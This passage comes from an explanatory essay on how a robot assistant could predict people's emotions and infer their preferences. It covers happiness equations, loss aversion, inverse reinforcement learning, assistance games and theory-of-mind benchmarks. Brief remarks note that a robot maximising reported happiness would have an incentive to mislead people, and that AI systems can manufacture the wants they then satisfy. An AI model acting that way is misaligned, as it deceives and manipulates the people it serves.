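The money-only version did better than one might expect, probably because people who win generally feel better than people who don't. But it largely failed on envy, guilt, gratitude and respect. It even got joy wrong, because observers expected players who shared the pot to be about as joyful as players who stole it and took home twice as much. The money-only version left out both fairness and reputation, so the comparison shows that a robot must consider more than money, but not how much each contributes.

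The right-hand column matters more for a robot that looks after one person. Observers thought, for example, that a software engineer would mind being taken advantage of more than a city councilman would, and so expected him to feel more envy after splitting with someone who stole. Only the full model captured much of this variation, but the researchers had given it other people's ratings of what each player valued. Those ratings were based on a face and a job title, so they were largely stereotypes. The result shows that a robot with the right information about someone's values could predict her emotions, but not how the robot would get that information.

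### What people report feeling

Like the maze experiments, both studies measure how well a model matches human observers, not whether the observers are right. Houlihan and colleagues note that people make systematic errors about others' emotions in some situations, so a robot that copied the observers would also make those errors.

There is some evidence that appraisals also predict the emotions people have in real life. Houlihan and colleagues cite a study of 6,000 real events in which a program used people's ratings of 25 appraisals to pick which of 14 emotions they had reported. It was right 51% of the time, far above the roughly 7% expected from random guessing, but still wrong in nearly half the cases.

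For gambling, the best evidence comes from Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*. In their first experiment, 26 people lay in a brain scanner and made 150 choices between a sure amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely results. After every two or three choices, they moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment. The equation that best explained their answers was, in words,

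happiness = w₀ + the sum over past rounds of γ^age × (w₁ × sure amount + w₂ × expected value + w₃ × prediction error)

"Age" is how many rounds ago something happened. The forgetting factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes older rounds count for less. The sure amount is zero in rounds where the person gambled, and the other two terms are zero in rounds where she took the sure amount. The researchers estimated the weights separately for each person and found that w₃ was typically larger than w₂.

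This explains why a result of £0, which leaves the player's money unchanged, can feel good or bad. If the gamble was between £2 and £0, its expected value was £1, so a result of £0 is a prediction error of −£1 and the round contributes w₂ − w₃, which is negative. If the gamble was between £0 and losing £2, its expected value was −£1, so the same result is a prediction error of +£1 and the round contributes w₃ − w₂, which is positive.

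The observers in the wheel experiment were broadly right about how winnings affect happiness. The amount won is the expected value plus the prediction error, so the first part of the experiment's happiness equation can be rewritten as 0.0386 × expected value + 0.0736 × prediction error. Observers therefore expected surprise to count for nearly twice as much as the expected value, and surprise also counted for more when Rutledge and colleagues' participants reported their own happiness.

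But each of the observers' judgments concerned a single spin, whereas real players carry their feelings over from one round to the next. The average forgetting factor was 0.61, so a win from five rounds ago had 0.61⁵, or about 8%, of the effect of a fresh one. To predict how the woman will take a loss, Walter should track how her last few rounds went. Her total winnings are less useful, because the people in the scanner started with £20 and finished with £28.51 on average, yet reported being no happier at the end.

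Expectations also affect happiness before people know the result. In another version of the experiment, players never learned the results of about half their gambles, and choosing a gamble with a good expected value still made them happier. Walter could soften a loss by warning the woman that she will probably lose, but she would enjoy herself less until she learned the result. Rutledge and colleagues calculate that an airline could leave its average passenger happier about a one-hour delay by first announcing a 50% chance of a six-hour one. A robot that tried only to maximise reported happiness would have the same incentive to mislead people.

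When Rutledge and colleagues fitted the equation to each person, it explained 47% of the variation in happiness on average. They then repeated the study as a smartphone game, collecting over 200,000 ratings from 18,420 players. In each of 92 groups of 200 players, all three terms had positive weights, and prediction error had a larger weight than expected value in all but one group. This consistency is impressive given that the players were unpaid and won only points, but for the same reason it is little evidence about serious losses. Even in the laboratory, the largest prizes were only about £3. The study's entry in FORRT's replication database, *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, lists a preregistered replication from 2021 that mostly confirmed the results.

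In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, however, Blain and Rutledge (2020) found that participants' happiness depended on how surprising it was to win or lose, not on how surprising the amount was. The participants had to learn how likely each option was to pay out, and the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. If the shell game works the same way, being wrong about the cup may upset the woman more than the size of the bet would suggest, but it would be rash to assume the same about losing a month's rent.

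People also differ in how strongly they react. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, used nearly the same equation with more than 1,000 gamblers and separated symptoms specific to depression from those specific to anxiety. Players with more depressive symptoms reacted less to prediction errors, and those with more anxious symptoms reacted more. The link with anxiety was weak (correlations of 0.04, 0.05 and 0.19 in three groups), so knowing that someone is anxious would improve Walter's prediction only slightly. Watching how she responds to a few wins and losses would probably help more.

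The finding about depression also shows a danger in measuring harm by changes in mood. A depressed player may show little reaction when she loses her savings, so a robot that gave priority to whoever reacted most would protect her last.

### How much worse a loss is than a gain

Loss aversion is the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Researchers usually measure it by offering people gambles with an equal chance of winning one amount and losing another. If someone accepts the risk of losing £10 only when she could win at least £20, her loss-aversion coefficient, λ, is 20/10 = 2. A person with a λ of 1 weighs gains and losses equally.

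*A unifying account of loss aversion and loneliness* puts the loss aversion coefficient λ at about 2, citing a meta-analysis with estimates from 1.8 to 2.1, but also cites work that disagrees. *RISK aversion in Italian forensic and non-forensic patients with schizophrenia spectrum disorders* casts more doubt on the effect, citing other studies that found no loss aversion for small to moderate amounts. According to *Exploring the Loss Aversion Scale's psychometric properties in Spain*, some researchers treat loss aversion as universal, while recent findings suggest that gains sometimes have as much impact as losses, or more.

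The disagreement could change Walter's advice. Suppose that in an honest game with three cups, the woman wins £30 if she picks the right cup and loses £10 if she doesn't, and she can only guess. With λ = 1, playing is worth 30 × 1/3 − 10 × 2/3, or about 3.3, so she should play. With λ = 2, the possible loss counts double, the total falls to about −3.3, and she should keep her money. The advice changes at λ = 1.5. If loss aversion disappears for small amounts, Walter should use different values of λ for a £10 bet and a £1,000 bet.

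The models of emotion don't agree either on whether losses count for more than gains. In the equation from the wheel experiment, with the expected value held fixed, each dollar below it lowers predicted happiness by 0.091 points and each dollar above it raises happiness by 0.056, a ratio of about 1.6. The value function in the "Split or Steal" model treats gains and losses alike. The equation for reported happiness also gives good and bad surprises the same weight, and it still outperformed more complicated alternatives. Perhaps people expect small losses to hurt more than they do. If so, a robot that relied on a person's choices to measure her feelings would be too cautious on her behalf, and would talk her out of small bets she would have enjoyed. But this is only a guess, because these experiments used different tasks and mostly trivial sums.

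### Where the rule goes wrong

Even with expectations and loss aversion built in, the rule that losing money is unpleasant fails in some ordinary cases, such as when a player loses on purpose to please a child. Suppose a grandmother bets her grandson £5 and deliberately picks the wrong cup. An equation that counts only her money predicts that she will be unhappy. The "Split or Steal" formula predicts that she will be even unhappier, because it counts ending up behind her grandson as a further loss and has no term for being glad that somebody else has won.

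An engineer could add one. If the grandmother values each pound in her grandson's hands *k* times as much as a pound in her own, losing is worth 5*k* − 5 to her, and she will be pleased to lose whenever *k* is greater than 1. But she probably isn't thinking about the money at all, so it would be more accurate to represent her goal as letting him win. Losing is then a success, and she will be disappointed if she picks the right cup by accident, or if Walter tries to help by pointing to it.

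Gifts raise a similar problem, because someone who gives a friend £20 loses as much money as someone who drops £20 in the street. The prediction error partly distinguishes the two cases, since the giver expected to part with her money. But people also expect their electricity bills, and few enjoy paying them. The giver feels differently because she wanted her friend to have the money.

*Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* reports direct evidence that other people's gains affect happiness. In its two studies, participants were happier when they received more and also when their partner did. Their own reward accounted for 16% and 20% of the variation in happiness, and their partner's for 5% and 6%. A friend or a grandchild presumably counts for more than a partner in an experiment. Walter would need to know who the other person is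 before it could predict whether the woman will mind losing to him.

None of the equations above includes how much money a person has. Economists often measure the value of money to someone by the logarithm of their wealth. On that measure, losing £50 is more than 1,000 times as bad for a person with £100 as for a person with £100,000. The "Split or Steal" formula also uses a logarithm, but applies it to the prize relative to what the player expected to win, so it would make the same prediction for two players with the same expectations and weights, however rich they were.

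Taking the players' wealth into account would help Walter estimate how much harm a loss does, but would not necessarily help it predict their facial expressions. A rich player who was certain of winning may look more upset than a poor player who never had much hope. The poor player suffers later, when she can't pay for something she needs. In the laboratory, a loss had almost no effect on happiness ten rounds later, but no one there had bet money they needed for rent. If Walter can help only one of the two players, it should help the poor one, even if the rich one looks sadder.

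The compulsive gambler is the hardest case, because a robot may predict her feelings correctly and still miss the harm to her. Suppose she has been trying to quit, but gambles anyway and wins. She is delighted, as every equation in this section would predict, but the win may also make her keener to play again. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* proposes that a pleasant surprise makes people value the anticipation of a reward more highly, and offers this as an explanation of gambling. The paper presents a general model, not a study of compulsive gamblers, but it suggests how a win could undo months of effort to quit.

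If Walter judged outcomes only by how pleasant or unpleasant they were for her, it would point at the correct cup and count her delight as a success. Whether pointing helps her depends on whether she wants to win tonight more than she wants to stop gambling, and Walter can't work that out from her smile.

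## Learning what a particular person wants

Walter can't tell from one smile whether the woman would rather win tonight or stop gambling, but weeks of her choices might show which she prefers. She may play whenever she passes a table, play only for small stakes, or walk home the long way to avoid the tables. Inverse reinforcement learning uses choices like these to estimate what each outcome is worth to the person choosing.

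In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies a reward, a number for how good each situation is, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward that would make that behaviour sensible. It is closely related to inverse planning, but estimates how much a person values things as well as which goal she has.

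### From choices to rewards

Suppose Walter doesn't know how much the woman values keeping her stake. If losing is worth 0 to her and winning is worth 10, as before, then guessing among three cups is worth about 3.3 and guessing between two is worth 5. If she plays with two cups and declines with three, keeping her stake must be worth between 3.3 and 5 to her. The 0 and the 10 are arbitrary, because doubling every value or adding the same amount to each would not change any of her choices.

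The general method describes the world as a set of states. In each state s the person takes an action a, which leads to other states with known probabilities. Her policy, π, is the action she takes in each state. As Oh sets out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, her policy must be the best one available under the reward, so for every state and every action

Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the total reward she can expect if she takes action a now and follows her usual policy afterwards, with later rewards counting for less.

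Many rewards pass this test. A reward of zero for everything passes whatever she does, because it makes every action equally good. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) therefore suggested choosing the reward under which her behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a program can do nearly as well as the person it learns from, judged by that person's own reward, without recovering the reward. This is good enough for a robot that takes over someone's job. But Walter needs to know the woman's reward because it has to evaluate actions she never takes herself, such as pointing or blocking.

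The method also assumes that people already know how to get what they want. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, drop this assumption and consider, for example, someone who is still finding out which films she likes. An observer that knows only that her mistakes become negligible on average can learn which option is best for her by assuming that she wants whatever she chose last. But they prove that no method is guaranteed to learn, from this knowledge alone, how much better that option is.

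The observer can learn more about a person's preferences if she keeps making noisily rational choices while her own estimates of the rewards improve. Suppose she ends up choosing thrillers 73% of the time and comedies 27%. The odds are about 2.7 to 1, or exp(1), so β times the difference in value is 1, and an observer who knows β can work out the difference. If she always chose thrillers, the observer couldn't tell whether she liked them slightly more than comedies or vastly more.

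### Telling wants from mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) identifies a deeper problem. It describes a person as a reward, R, and a planner, p, which turns the reward into behaviour, p(R). The planner contains all her biases, oversights and errors. A robot sees only the behaviour and has to work out both R and p.

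Suppose the ball is under the right cup and the woman lifts the left one. All of these explanations fit:

| What she wants | Where she thinks the ball is | How she chooses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To win | Left | Sensibly |
| To lose | Right | Sensibly |
| To win | Right | She always does the opposite of what would help her |
| Nothing in particular | Anywhere | She always reaches to the left |

Walter could rule out some of these explanations by watching her play with transparent cups. If she picks the cup with the ball, she probably wanted to win before and had lost track of the ball. But a woman who wants to lose and always does the opposite of what would help her would pick the same cup. The two women would behave identically in every game, so Walter couldn't tell them apart by watching longer.

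Armstrong and Mindermann prove this in general. For any planner p, they define a reversed planner −p, which treats every reward as its opposite: −p(R) = p(−R). A person with the opposite reward and the reversed planner behaves the same way as the original person, because the two minus signs cancel: −p(−R) = p(R). They assume that the robot already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more data would not help. They also show that, whatever the robot does, its choice would be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward that it cannot rule out.

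Choosing the simplest of the explanations that fit the data equally well, as scientists often do, doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and adding two minus signs barely lengthens a program. Some other absurd explanations are also very short, such as that she wants to do exactly what she does and always succeeds. A realistic explanation has to specify each of her biases and its strength. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence what people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that absurd explanations are among the simplest, under mild assumptions about the programming language, but they only argue informally that the realistic one is longer.

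The table's first two rows differ in belief as well as desire, and the same behaviour can also be consistent with more than one set of beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far different models of the world can fit the same behaviour, and what an observer can still predict without knowing which model is right.

### Assumptions that break the tie

Every day, people judge what others want and when they have made a mistake, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what counts as a reasonable choice, and that nobody could derive these assumptions from behaviour alone. A robot would need some of them too.

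A robot that infers what people want from what they do is usually built to assume noisy rationality, meaning that people tend to choose what serves their goals but sometimes make random mistakes. This assumption rules out the possibility that a woman always does the opposite of what would help her, but it also leads the robot to mistake habits and regular errors for preferences. If a compulsive gambler plays every night, the robot will conclude that she values gambling highly.

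An engineer could add known biases to the model, such as giving too much weight to immediate pleasures. The robot could then consider that she might be playing every night against her own wishes. But in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that psychologists may not have discovered every important bias. Somebody also has to decide which of her habits to treat as biases and which as preferences.

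Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer to assume that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention, an idea known as resource rationality. Under this assumption, a decision that someone has thought about at length is better evidence of what she wants than a quick one. The gambler's decision to quit after an afternoon with her bank statements should count for more than a bet she makes in three seconds. The assumption also makes a reversed planner implausible, because working out the best action and then avoiding it wastes limited attention. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a version of this idea and thought it extremely difficult to carry out. They also objected that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. That objection seems weaker if the robot assumes only that people think efficiently and assumes nothing about their goals.

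Walter could also believe what she says she wants. But talking is behaviour too, so the robot would have to assume that people mostly mean what they say and know what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions can change how people describe their own values.

The result is less alarming in practice than it sounds, because engineers can dismiss the idea that everyone who plays to win secretly wants to lose. Cases like the gambler's are harder, because even her friends might disagree about what she wants. Better algorithms won't remove the need for assumptions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) presents a much simpler way to compute a reward, but the method still has to fix part of the answer by convention. If its model of how people choose is wrong, the reward it finds may not match what the person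 wants.

### Serving a reward that only the person knows

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out two other problems. A robot that copies a person's reward will want coffee for itself in the morning, when it should want her to have coffee. Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that she does the task as efficiently as possible, as if she were alone. But someone who knows that a robot is learning from her might slow down, explain the steps, or show it where she keeps the spare coffee.

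Their alternative is now usually called an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and share one reward, but only the person knows what it is. The game consists of:

- the possible states of the world, s;
- the actions open to the person and to the robot;
- the probability of each next state, given what both of them do;
- θ, a description of what the person wants, which only she can observe;
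- the shared reward, R(s, person's action, robot's action; θ);
- the starting probabilities of each state and each θ, which both players know;
- a discount, γ, which makes later rewards count for less.

Both players try to maximise the total reward, so the robot has a reason to learn θ and the person has a reason to teach the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the players can act optimally using only the current state, the robot's probabilities for θ, and the person's knowledge of θ.

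In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she were alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that saw this, and had started with every θ equally likely, would infer only that θ is above 0.5, estimate it at 0.75, and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gets 1, and the robot infers that she values them about equally. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 in the first step and gains 3.2 in the second.

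This woman has to know how the robot will interpret what she does. In the version of the game in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), either player can calculate the robot's current probabilities for θ, because both know the starting probabilities. A real person won't know them, and may not realise that the robot is learning from her. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) relaxes the requirement of perfect coordination by giving algorithms that let both sides learn good strategies over repeated rounds, but a person would still have to behave as the algorithm assumes.

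### When to ask

Because the robot is unsure of θ, asking is sometimes its best option. Suppose Walter knows where the ball is but not whether the woman wants to win or, like the grandmother playing her grandson, intends to lose. Pointing is worth +10 if she wants to win and −10 if she intends to lose. Doing nothing is worth 0. Asking first subtracts 1 for the interruption, but Walter then knows whether to point.

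If Walter is 70% sure that she wants to win, pointing is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4

and asking is worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 − 1 = 6

Asking saves Walter 10 whenever pointing would have been a mistake, so Walter should ask rather than point unless it is at least 90% confident. Below 10% confidence, it should do neither, since even a question would probably waste her time.

These figures are based on her following Walter's pointing and answering correctly. If she misunderstands the question or gives the wrong answer one time in ten, asking at 70% confidence is worth 5, still better than pointing. If she does so one time in five, it is worth 4, the same as pointing, so a muddled question can be useless even if asking it is very little trouble.

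The penalty for asking also depends on the setting. If her grandson is listening, asking "Do you want to lose?" would spoil the game. If that raises the penalty to 4, asking is worth 3 and Walter should point, although whispering would be better still. A household robot that asked about every cup, plate and light switch, at a penalty of 1 each time, would soon become a nuisance, so it should ask only about things it can't work out, and it should remember the answers.

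*EgoAsk* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which robots that asked questions learned concepts better, but their users did not spend significantly less time teaching. The comparison also found that users' control over the process mattered. But people may dislike a robot that works everything out without asking. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes a system that infers people's motivations from their behaviour, and warns that users may feel uncomfortable with how much the system can tell about them.

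### Experiments with individual preferences

Researchers have tried to learn individual preferences from many sources. *PARAssist* (2026) describes systems that learn someone's preferred driving style by asking which journey in each pair she would choose, others that watch how she makes her part of a pizza, and others that use a language model to turn a few examples of how she tidies up into general rules.

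The largest test of an assistance game so far took place in the video game Minecraft. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses without showing it the plans. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. The assistant used one neural network to predict both the house and the person's next moves, then used those predictions to search for helpful actions.

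In simulation, the assistance-game program built about 26% of the house and reduced the simulated person's building actions from 245 to 179. A program trained to imitate a human helper built about 3%. Real players rated the assistance-game program 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitation program 1.7 and an expert human helper 4.0. Players were impressed that the assistance-game program learned from corrections, removing the remaining wrong blocks after someone removed one or two.

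To train the assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a model of how people build. Noisy rationality, the usual assumption about how people choose, worked badly even though the game had a clear goal. A simulated builder based on it finished 96% of the house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. A model that imitated recordings of five players and also planned ahead finished 44%, and it predicted individual moves much better than noisy rationality did.

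The experimenters assigned the Minecraft players a house to build, so the assistant was learning a goal more than a personal taste. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests phone assistants on personal tastes directly. Each assistant has access to a record of a user's activity across 26 apps and has to carry out 130 tasks the way that user would like. It can infer some of the user's preferences from the record, but can learn others only by asking.

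| Model | Tasks completed successfully | Score on preferences it could infer | Score on preferences it had to ask about | Questions per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7 | 76.3 | 51.3 | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2 | 74.2 | 41.5 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2 | 69.2 | 40.1 | 0.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2 | 73.0 | 39.3 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0 | 67.5 | 21.1 | 0.08 |

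The assistants mostly knew how to operate the apps. Claude Opus 5 scored 91.6% for carrying out the required actions, but it completed fewer than half the tasks as the user wanted. All five models asked too few questions. The average task had 0.89 preferences that the assistant could learn only by asking, and even Opus 5 asked roughly one question every three tasks. Ranking the models by how much they asked gives the same order as ranking them by how well they did on these preferences.

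Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that assistants ask few questions because developers usually train them on people's ratings of single responses, and a question tends to look less helpful than a confident answer. An assistance game would reward a question that led to a better result later.

There is less evidence from physical robots. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), 12 people corrected a simulated robot arm in ordinary language, and the system updated its estimate of what each person wanted after every correction. By the end of the sequence, it had learned the person's reward. The study used a simulation because some of the methods compared made the arm move erratically, and the researchers tried the participants' corrections on the real arm afterwards. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) concerns people with paralysis and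 simpler preferences: how fast a kitchen robot should move, how often it should announce its actions, and how close it should come. A robot can ask about these once and save the answers, provided it lets the person change them.

### What people choose, say, and would want if they knew more

All these systems treat what a person chooses or says as evidence of what she wants. For the compulsive gambler, this evidence conflicts. She chooses to play, and if Walter asks her at the table, she says she wants to win, but on Sunday she said she wanted to quit.

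She might want something else if she were better informed. If the operator has palmed the ball, she would probably rather keep her money, and Walter can find out by telling her what happened. Telling people the facts is often the best way to learn their informed preferences, because the robot doesn't have to guess what they would think and they can make up their own minds.

Her preference could be informed and still harm her. She might know the odds, remember how she felt after last month's losses, and still want to bet the rent. The grandmother also makes an informed choice to lose money, but few people would think Walter should stop her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish preferences about one's own welfare from preferences that take everything into account, including other people. A robot that recognised only the first kind would treat the grandmother's generosity as a mistake.

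A robot can't assume that satisfying someone's preferences is good for her if it helped to create them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) points out that an AI system can learn to make it easier to consume or harder to leave, and then satisfy the resulting wants. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form many of their preferences while interacting with such systems, so a high satisfaction score can't show whether a system respected someone's choices or shaped them.

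### Are preferences the wrong target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should not take preferences as their target. One reason is that people construct preferences from deeper values and reasons. Suppose Walter knows only that the woman prefers an evening at the gaming table to an evening at home. It can't tell whether she would enjoy a card game with friends. If it knew that she gambles for the company, it could suggest such a game.

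Another reason is that some choices have no best answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to stay in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, or move to one with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option and still not consider them equally good. A robot that gives each option a single number can't represent this, because it must either rank one above the other or treat them as equal.

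Preferences also change. Sometimes people learn more about what they like, and a robot can allow for that by trying to satisfy their informed preferences. But a person may also take up an art form in order to come to appreciate it, or stop wanting things because she has no hope of getting them. Her later preferences are then not necessarily better informed than her earlier ones, so the robot needs another reason to serve one set over the other.

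Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead follow standards for good assistants that the people it affects would negotiate. A good assistant would admit when it was unsure what someone wanted, and help her with a hard choice without making it for her. It would sometimes put her values ahead of her immediate request, and it would refuse to harm others on her behalf. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily weigh quality against cost.

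Defenders of assistance games can reply that θ can be more than a simple list of likes. Laidlaw and colleagues allow it to be any information that describes the shared goal, which could include a promise or a wish to change. But the more θ can include, the harder it is to learn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. She may like apples more, or she may have wanted exactly that sequence of purchases. If the robot allows for any possible preference, it can't tell which from her behaviour.

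*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) agrees that satisfying preferences is the wrong aim but disputes the remedy. It argues that even coherent and legitimate preferences often harm society, and that a negotiation may endorse unacceptable values if some of the negotiators hold them. It proposes a minimum standard that no AI system may violate, whatever people want. This standard would settle what Walter should do if the woman asked for help robbing the operator, but not what Walter should do about most of the requests she might make at the table.

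The critique has not yet changed the field much. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that a good assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences. Their argument is about what the assistant should do with those preferences, so Walter would need the methods in this section even if they are right.

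The main objection to going beyond preferences is paternalism. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI system may resist a person's stated wishes for the sake of her long-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) raises the same conflict between a person's present and future selves, and warns that a system that favours the future self can undermine her ability to make choices that are really her own.

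*Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that users should choose how much an assistant pushes back, see its reasons, and be able to overrule it, though it notes that this does not remove all paternalism. For most people this is sensible. The gambler, however, could overrule Walter as soon as she reached the table. She might do better to tell Walter on Sunday not to help her gamble, and to have any change to this rule take effect only after a day. Walter would then be following her instructions rather than deciding what is good for her.

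## How well current language models and robots model people

To follow a rule like that, Walter would have to recognise that the woman was on her way to gamble and not to the café next door. A robot built today would probably leave much of this work to a language model, as the robot arm that inferred a person's hidden picture did. Researchers have tested such models for theory of mind for several years, mostly with short written stories. The tests measure different abilities, which in the shell game would be:

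- naming what the woman believes: she thinks the ball is under the left cup;
- predicting what she will do: she will lift that cup;
- judging what she did: lifting it was reasonable, given what she had seen;
- acting on all this in time: Walter points at the middle cup before she lifts the left one.

Walter ultimately needs the last ability. Judging matters too, because a robot that found her choice unreasonable might conclude that she wanted to lose, when she only lacked information. But a high score for naming beliefs, the easiest of the four to test, is weak evidence of the other three.

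### The mouldy crisps

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested the first three abilities with the same stories. In one story, Mary picks up a can of mouldy crisps in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to determine whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, predict whether she will pay for the crisps or report them, and then, given that she paid, judge whether that was reasonable. The story doesn't mention what Mary sees or thinks, so the model has to infer that she can't see into the can.

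The test has 1,147 stories on topics such as faulty second-hand goods, locked phones and unseen cheating. Language models wrote the stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that three human checkers all considered valid. Every question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Model | Naming what the person knows | Predicting the action | Judging the action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
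| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

All five of these models, which date from 2024 and 2025, nearly always answered correctly that the person was unaware of the problem, but GPT-5 still predicted the wrong action more than a third of the time. GPT-4o did far worse than guessing on the last question because it usually labelled a sensible action unreasonable. Gu and colleagues also gave 150 of the questions to people, whose accuracy dropped much less between the first question and the other two.

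In another story, Emily is carrying a heavy toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and her neighbour sees her. GPT-4o, asked to reason step by step, predicted that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and alert animal control. But the neighbour doesn't know about the snake, and is more likely to offer to help carry the box. Walter is prone to the same error because its X-ray vision lets it see things that the people around it can't.

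The models did much better when Gu and colleagues reminded each model of its own answer to the first question in the prompt for the second. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.9% for predicting actions and from 24.9% to 84.1% for judging them. GPT-4o reached 82.8% for predictions but only 42.2% for judgments. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state had little effect. When the researchers combined the reminder with an instruction to think about what each person was aware of, all three models they tested scored above 90% on both predictions and judgments.

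Gu and colleagues regard the need for such specific help as a sign of fragility. It is more encouraging for a robot's designer, who can write a program that sends the model the first question and adds its answer to the second. The difficulty is knowing what to ask about. Only the mould matters in Mary's story, but there are hundreds of facts about a real kitchen that someone might not know.

Help that improves a model's predictions of actions can also worsen its judgments. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß repeated the test on three fairly small models in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026). One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, correctly identified what the person knew 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted the person's action only 28.9% of the time. Showing it a similar question with the answer raised its accuracy on actions to 66.0% but lowered its accuracy on judgments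 from 26.2% to 14.0%.

Saxena and colleagues also tested three models on how people's mental states change from scene to scene, with seven or eight possible answers to each question. The best model scored only 42.2%, even with a table of the correct mental states in the prompt. Walter would have to track these changes in every round, as the woman learned more about the swindler and about Walter.

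### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In every SimpleToM story, the main character is unaware of the problem, so a program that always answered "not aware" would score 100% on the first question. The tiny Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.8% on it, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored only 62.1%. This suggests that a model can score high by tending to give one answer.

One way to detect such a shortcut is to alter a story so that the right answer changes. If the crisps are in a clear bag, Mary can probably see the mould and will put the bag back. A program that has only learned that customers in these stories never notice anything will still predict that she pays. Cuzzolin cites a 2023 finding by Tomer Ullman that trivial alterations to theory-of-mind tasks made language models fail. He adds that most researchers on the subject have reached sceptical conclusions.

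Walter would have to get both versions right. If it assumed that everyone who reaches for the wrong cup is mistaken, it would help the woman in the shell game but spoil the grandmother's attempt to lose to her grandson.

Researchers can also search automatically for stories that are hard for models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such test, ExploreToM, on which GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B did only slightly better than chance. Training on its stories raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points, but the models may have learned more about how these stories work than about how people do.

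### Nine tests at once

*Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, October 2026) is the broadest recent comparison, with results for 12 models on 11,117 questions from nine existing tests. Seven of the models were ordinary language models. The other five, including one called Jev, were decision models, which choose from a list of answers and give a probability for each.

The table shows four of the models. FANToM uses conversations in which the participants have different information, ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states and social situations, and Hi-ToM contains questions about beliefs about other people's beliefs. The last column weights all nine tests equally.

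| Model | FANToM | ToMBench | SimpleToM | Hi-ToM | All nine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jev | 79.6% | 76.7% | 59.1% | 59.7% | 73.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.6% | 75.1% | 55.2% | 55.8% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 72.2% | 73.8% | 49.7% | 64.9% | 70.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.8% | 70.0% | 67.0% | 41.6% | 65.4% |

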